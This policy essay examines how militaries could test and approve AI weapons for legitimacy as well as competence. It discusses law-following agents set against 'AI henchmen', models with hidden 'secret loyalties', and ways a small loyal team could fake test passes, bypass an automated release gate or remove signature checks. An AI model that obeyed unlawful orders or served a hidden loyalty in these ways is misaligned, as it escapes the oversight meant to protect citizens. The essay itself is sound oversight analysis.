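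Proposals for better military testing tend to focus on competence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon run its own tests instead of relying on vendors, keep testing models after it buys them, and measure how well people and AI work together. This would catch many faults, but a system could pass every test and still carry out an illegal order. Forethought argues that even a perfectly aligned AI would be catastrophic if it loyally served someone staging a coup.

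The small recogniser aboard a munition has no information about who launched it. A test of legitimacy therefore has to cover the software around the model, which checks orders, limits the area of the flight and holds the list of permitted targets. A hypothetical test might replay a set of orders like these:

| Order | Correct response |
|---|---|
| An authorized commander orders an attack on tanks inside the approved area | Accept |
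| The same commander orders an attack in the country's own capital | Refuse, unless a second authority has approved it |
| Someone outside the chain of command uses a stolen code | Refuse |
| The officials entitled to cancel the mission cancel it | Stop |

A computer could run these cases on every new version as easily as it counts errors on ambulances. Deciding the correct response to each case is harder. Lawyers may disagree about whether an emergency order is valid, and in a crisis the leader's lawyers will say that it is. If the leader's staff decide which responses are correct, the test will only confirm that the weapon obeys the leader.

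Language models that plan operations or rank targets can read both the orders and the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe et al. (2025) propose that AI agents in government should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so serves their principal and seems worth the risk. Under their proposal, anyone deploying an agent in a high-stakes government role would first have to demonstrate that it follows the law.

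This would make legitimacy a condition of release and give someone the job of judging it. O'Keefe et al. think it matters most in government because legal immunity often protects officials from accountability afterwards. They don't expect agents to obey every law or avoid all legal risk, and they are unsure which laws to include beyond central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law. A tester would need a much more definite list. Tests also can't rule out behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in a model.

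### Why a leader might need the testers

People who try to seize power and fail often end up in prison or dead, so a leader who relied on automated weapons would want to be very sure that they worked and obeyed. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how civilian governments could lose control of their forces, discusses an older finding that rulers both need and fear the institutions that use force for them. AI gives the state more capacity but makes the ruler depend on AI agents, the companies that provide them, and anyone who can tell him whether the latest version is safe to use.

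Each retraining renews the program's dependence on its testers. A program that produces a version every week has to ask them for confirmation 52 times a year, and they can refuse, delay or report what they have seen. Reporting may be the most powerful of these, because plots usually have to stay secret. If each person involved in testing has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting a suspicious program, the chance that at least one reports it is 87 percent with 40 people and 19 percent with four.

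The testers would also have to notice something worth reporting. A request to add images of the country's own police vehicles and government buildings to the test set might be a warning sign, but a lawful force would want the same images to make sure that its weapons did not attack those vehicles and buildings.

The one prominent refusal has come from a supplier, Anthropic, which would not let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected these limits on February 27, 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

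Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons and to mass surveillance for different reasons. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, the company refused autonomous weapons only until its models could be relied on not to fire on civilians or friendly soldiers. That objection is about competence and no longer applies once the models are good enough. The objection to mass surveillance concerns legitimacy, so better models would not resolve it and might make the surveillance worse.

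Anthropic's refusal did little to stop the Pentagon, which soon cleared other companies for the classified networks where Anthropic had long been the only one allowed. The refusal was more effective as a public warning. Forethought credits the dispute with putting autonomous weapons and surveillance on the agenda in Congress. A tester who refused in secret would neither stop the department nor warn the public, because the department could replace the tester without anyone outside knowing.

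### Why a leader might manage without them

A tester who rejects this week's version leaves last week's in use, whereas soldiers who refuse orders can leave a leader with no force at all. A coup may also be over in days, too quickly for the enemy's new camouflage or vehicles to matter, so the leader could stop retraining. Testers have more influence over repression that lasts for years, because opponents learn to avoid the weapons and the leader needs new versions to find them.

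Many testers also lack the power to reject a system. The Pentagon's test director can't veto production, the department's waiver board can waive most rules that aren't in a statute, and Forethought notes that the directive on autonomous weapons could be rescinded at any time. Some contracts may never reach a tester, since experimental uses and research projects might not require testing or a risk assessment, according to the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*.

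None of this requires bad intentions. CNAS (2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." That judgement is defensible in a foreign war, but it normalizes overruling people who ask for more time, and a leader with worse motives could overrule them on the same grounds.

Automation makes the problem worse because a leader would not need to persuade 40 testers. Four loyal engineers with access to the pipeline and the test images could retrain a model, run it through the automated release gate and read the results. If the leader chose engineers who each had only a 1 percent chance of reporting the program, the chance of at least one report would fall to about 4 percent.

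A leader who wants to frighten people off the streets may not need a very accurate targeting model. A lawful army might reject a version that mistakes 4 in 100 ambulances for military vehicles, while this leader might accept 40 in 100 and even find that the errors added to the fear. He would still care a great deal about whether the weapons attacked his own guards, but a small, loyal team could check that.

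The abuse may also be too gradual for any tester to recognize. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cites research which found that elected leaders who weaken democracy today more often do it by steadily expanding their own powers than by a classic coup. One update might let border drones identify individual vehicles, another might extend their flights to cities, and a third might add a list of wanted people. Each update could come with a legal memo and pass its tests.

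For these reasons, testers are a poor barrier against a determined leader who controls their department. They are more useful as witnesses, if there are enough of them and they can safely talk to someone outside it.

### Dividing the approval

One remedy is to require approval from a body that the leader can't dismiss. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single national project to build very advanced AI, calls for Congress to give a board of technical experts legal power over key decisions. The board could forbid the project from training a new model or giving an existing one wider permissions. A similar board for weapons could not review every weekly version, but it could control changes to the target list, the operating area and the rules about whose orders a weapon accepts.

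Every body has to agree for this to work. If any one of three could approve a version, a leader would need only the most compliant. The number of bodies also matters less than what they depend on. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* compares the problem to dividing an army into rival forces so that no one commander can seize power. Division helps only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering control. Mathematicians call this a hitting-set problem, in which the aim is to find the smallest group that includes at least one part of every path. In this invented example, the paths are three ways to stop a bad version:

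| Way to stop the version | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Testers reject it | The test office and the Pentagon's data centre |
| An auditor warns Congress | The auditor and the Pentagon's data centre |
| The supplier suspends it | The supplier and the Pentagon's data centre |

Whoever controls the data centre can disable all three of the government's apparent safeguards. If the auditor kept its own copy of the records and the supplier had its own connection to the model, a plotter would have to take control of at least three separate things.

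*A research agenda for secret loyalties* and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend buying from several companies, because one compromised model would then control only part of the force. But a buyer with eight suppliers can also ignore a refusal by any one of them. Buying from several companies would protect better if they all had to meet the same legal limits, so that the department could not escape those limits by changing supplier.

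Giving several parties a veto also creates new dangers. A small group that can block every update could leave troops with a weapon that doesn't recognise the enemy, and a supplier able to switch off an army's models would have alarming power. Forethought accepts that safeguards can slow adoption, and prefers those that don't seriously weaken a democracy against its foreign competitors. It therefore makes sense to require several approvals for changes to what a weapon may do or who can command it, and fewer for updates that only slightly improve recognition of the same targets.

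### Safeguards when software runs the tests

If a body outside the chain of command controls the test images, the program can't fake a pass by training the model on them. But a leader who doesn't need an honest pass can assemble other images. The arrangement works only if the weapon can't load a version without that body's digital signature. Software could then run all the tests, and the outside body would still control the release. Even so, engineers with enough time and physical access to the weapons might remove the signature check.

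Limits on use do not depend on who runs the tests. Forethought suggests limiting how much autonomous force one person can command, requiring several people to authorize certain uses, and restricting weapons to set areas. An automated regression test could confirm that each new version keeps these limits, which is much easier than confirming that it recognises every kind of ambulance. The people restrained by the limits must not be able to change them.

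Outside audits could become more valuable as testing is automated, because fewer insiders would remain to notice a problem. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* observes that every institution now positioned to evaluate the most advanced models belongs to the executive branch, which has no incentive to check models for loyalty to itself. The paper recommends that Congress give the job to the Government Accountability Office or to a new body equally independent of the president.

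The same commentary explains why the companies can't simply be trusted to resist. The executive branch awards their contracts, licenses exports of the chips they need, enforces antitrust law and decides which products are secure enough to buy. A company may therefore act on an administration's wishes without being ordered to. Outside auditors also pose a risk, because the access that lets them verify a model can also let them shape it. An auditor should be able to copy and test a model but not alter the version in use, and should not rely on test software from the company or the department.

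Reporting to a legislature can also continue after testing is automated, and software can produce much of the evidence. Forethought proposes complete logs of the government's use of AI, which would have the legal status of federal records, and automatic alerts to a court or a congressional committee. Military whistleblowers would be free to talk to Congress. For a retrained weapon, the log could record who changed its target list, who approved the version and whether anyone had waived a test. A computer can keep these records more reliably than a busy officer, but a committee still has to read them and be willing to act, and in a sudden coup it would probably act too late.

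A weaker version relies on publicity inside a company. *A red line and oversight framework for government AI*, by a former employee of Google DeepMind, proposes a seven-person body to review sensitive government contracts, normally within ten business days. The body could not block a contract, but if the chief executive overruled it and most of its members stood by their finding, a yearly report to the company's AI staff would include the override in a count of overrides. Management would have to give 30 days' notice before changing the body's mandate and disclose any unresolved findings.

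Overrides are easy to count, and a legislature could also require a count of waived tests. Such a count would do little to restrain a leader who no longer cared about embarrassment. The framework also requires sensitive systems to run in the cloud, where the company can monitor and suspend them. This would rule out a munition that has to work after losing its radio link.

Congress is considering firmer rules in a draft defence bill that would write the review of autonomous weapons into law. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to include strong guardrails in the bill.

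Human authority over force protects well against a machine that makes its own decisions, but much less well against a coup, in which someone with that authority abuses it. A law aimed at preventing coups would have to specify who must approve a weapon before anyone can use it domestically, and ensure that these people do not all answer to the same person.
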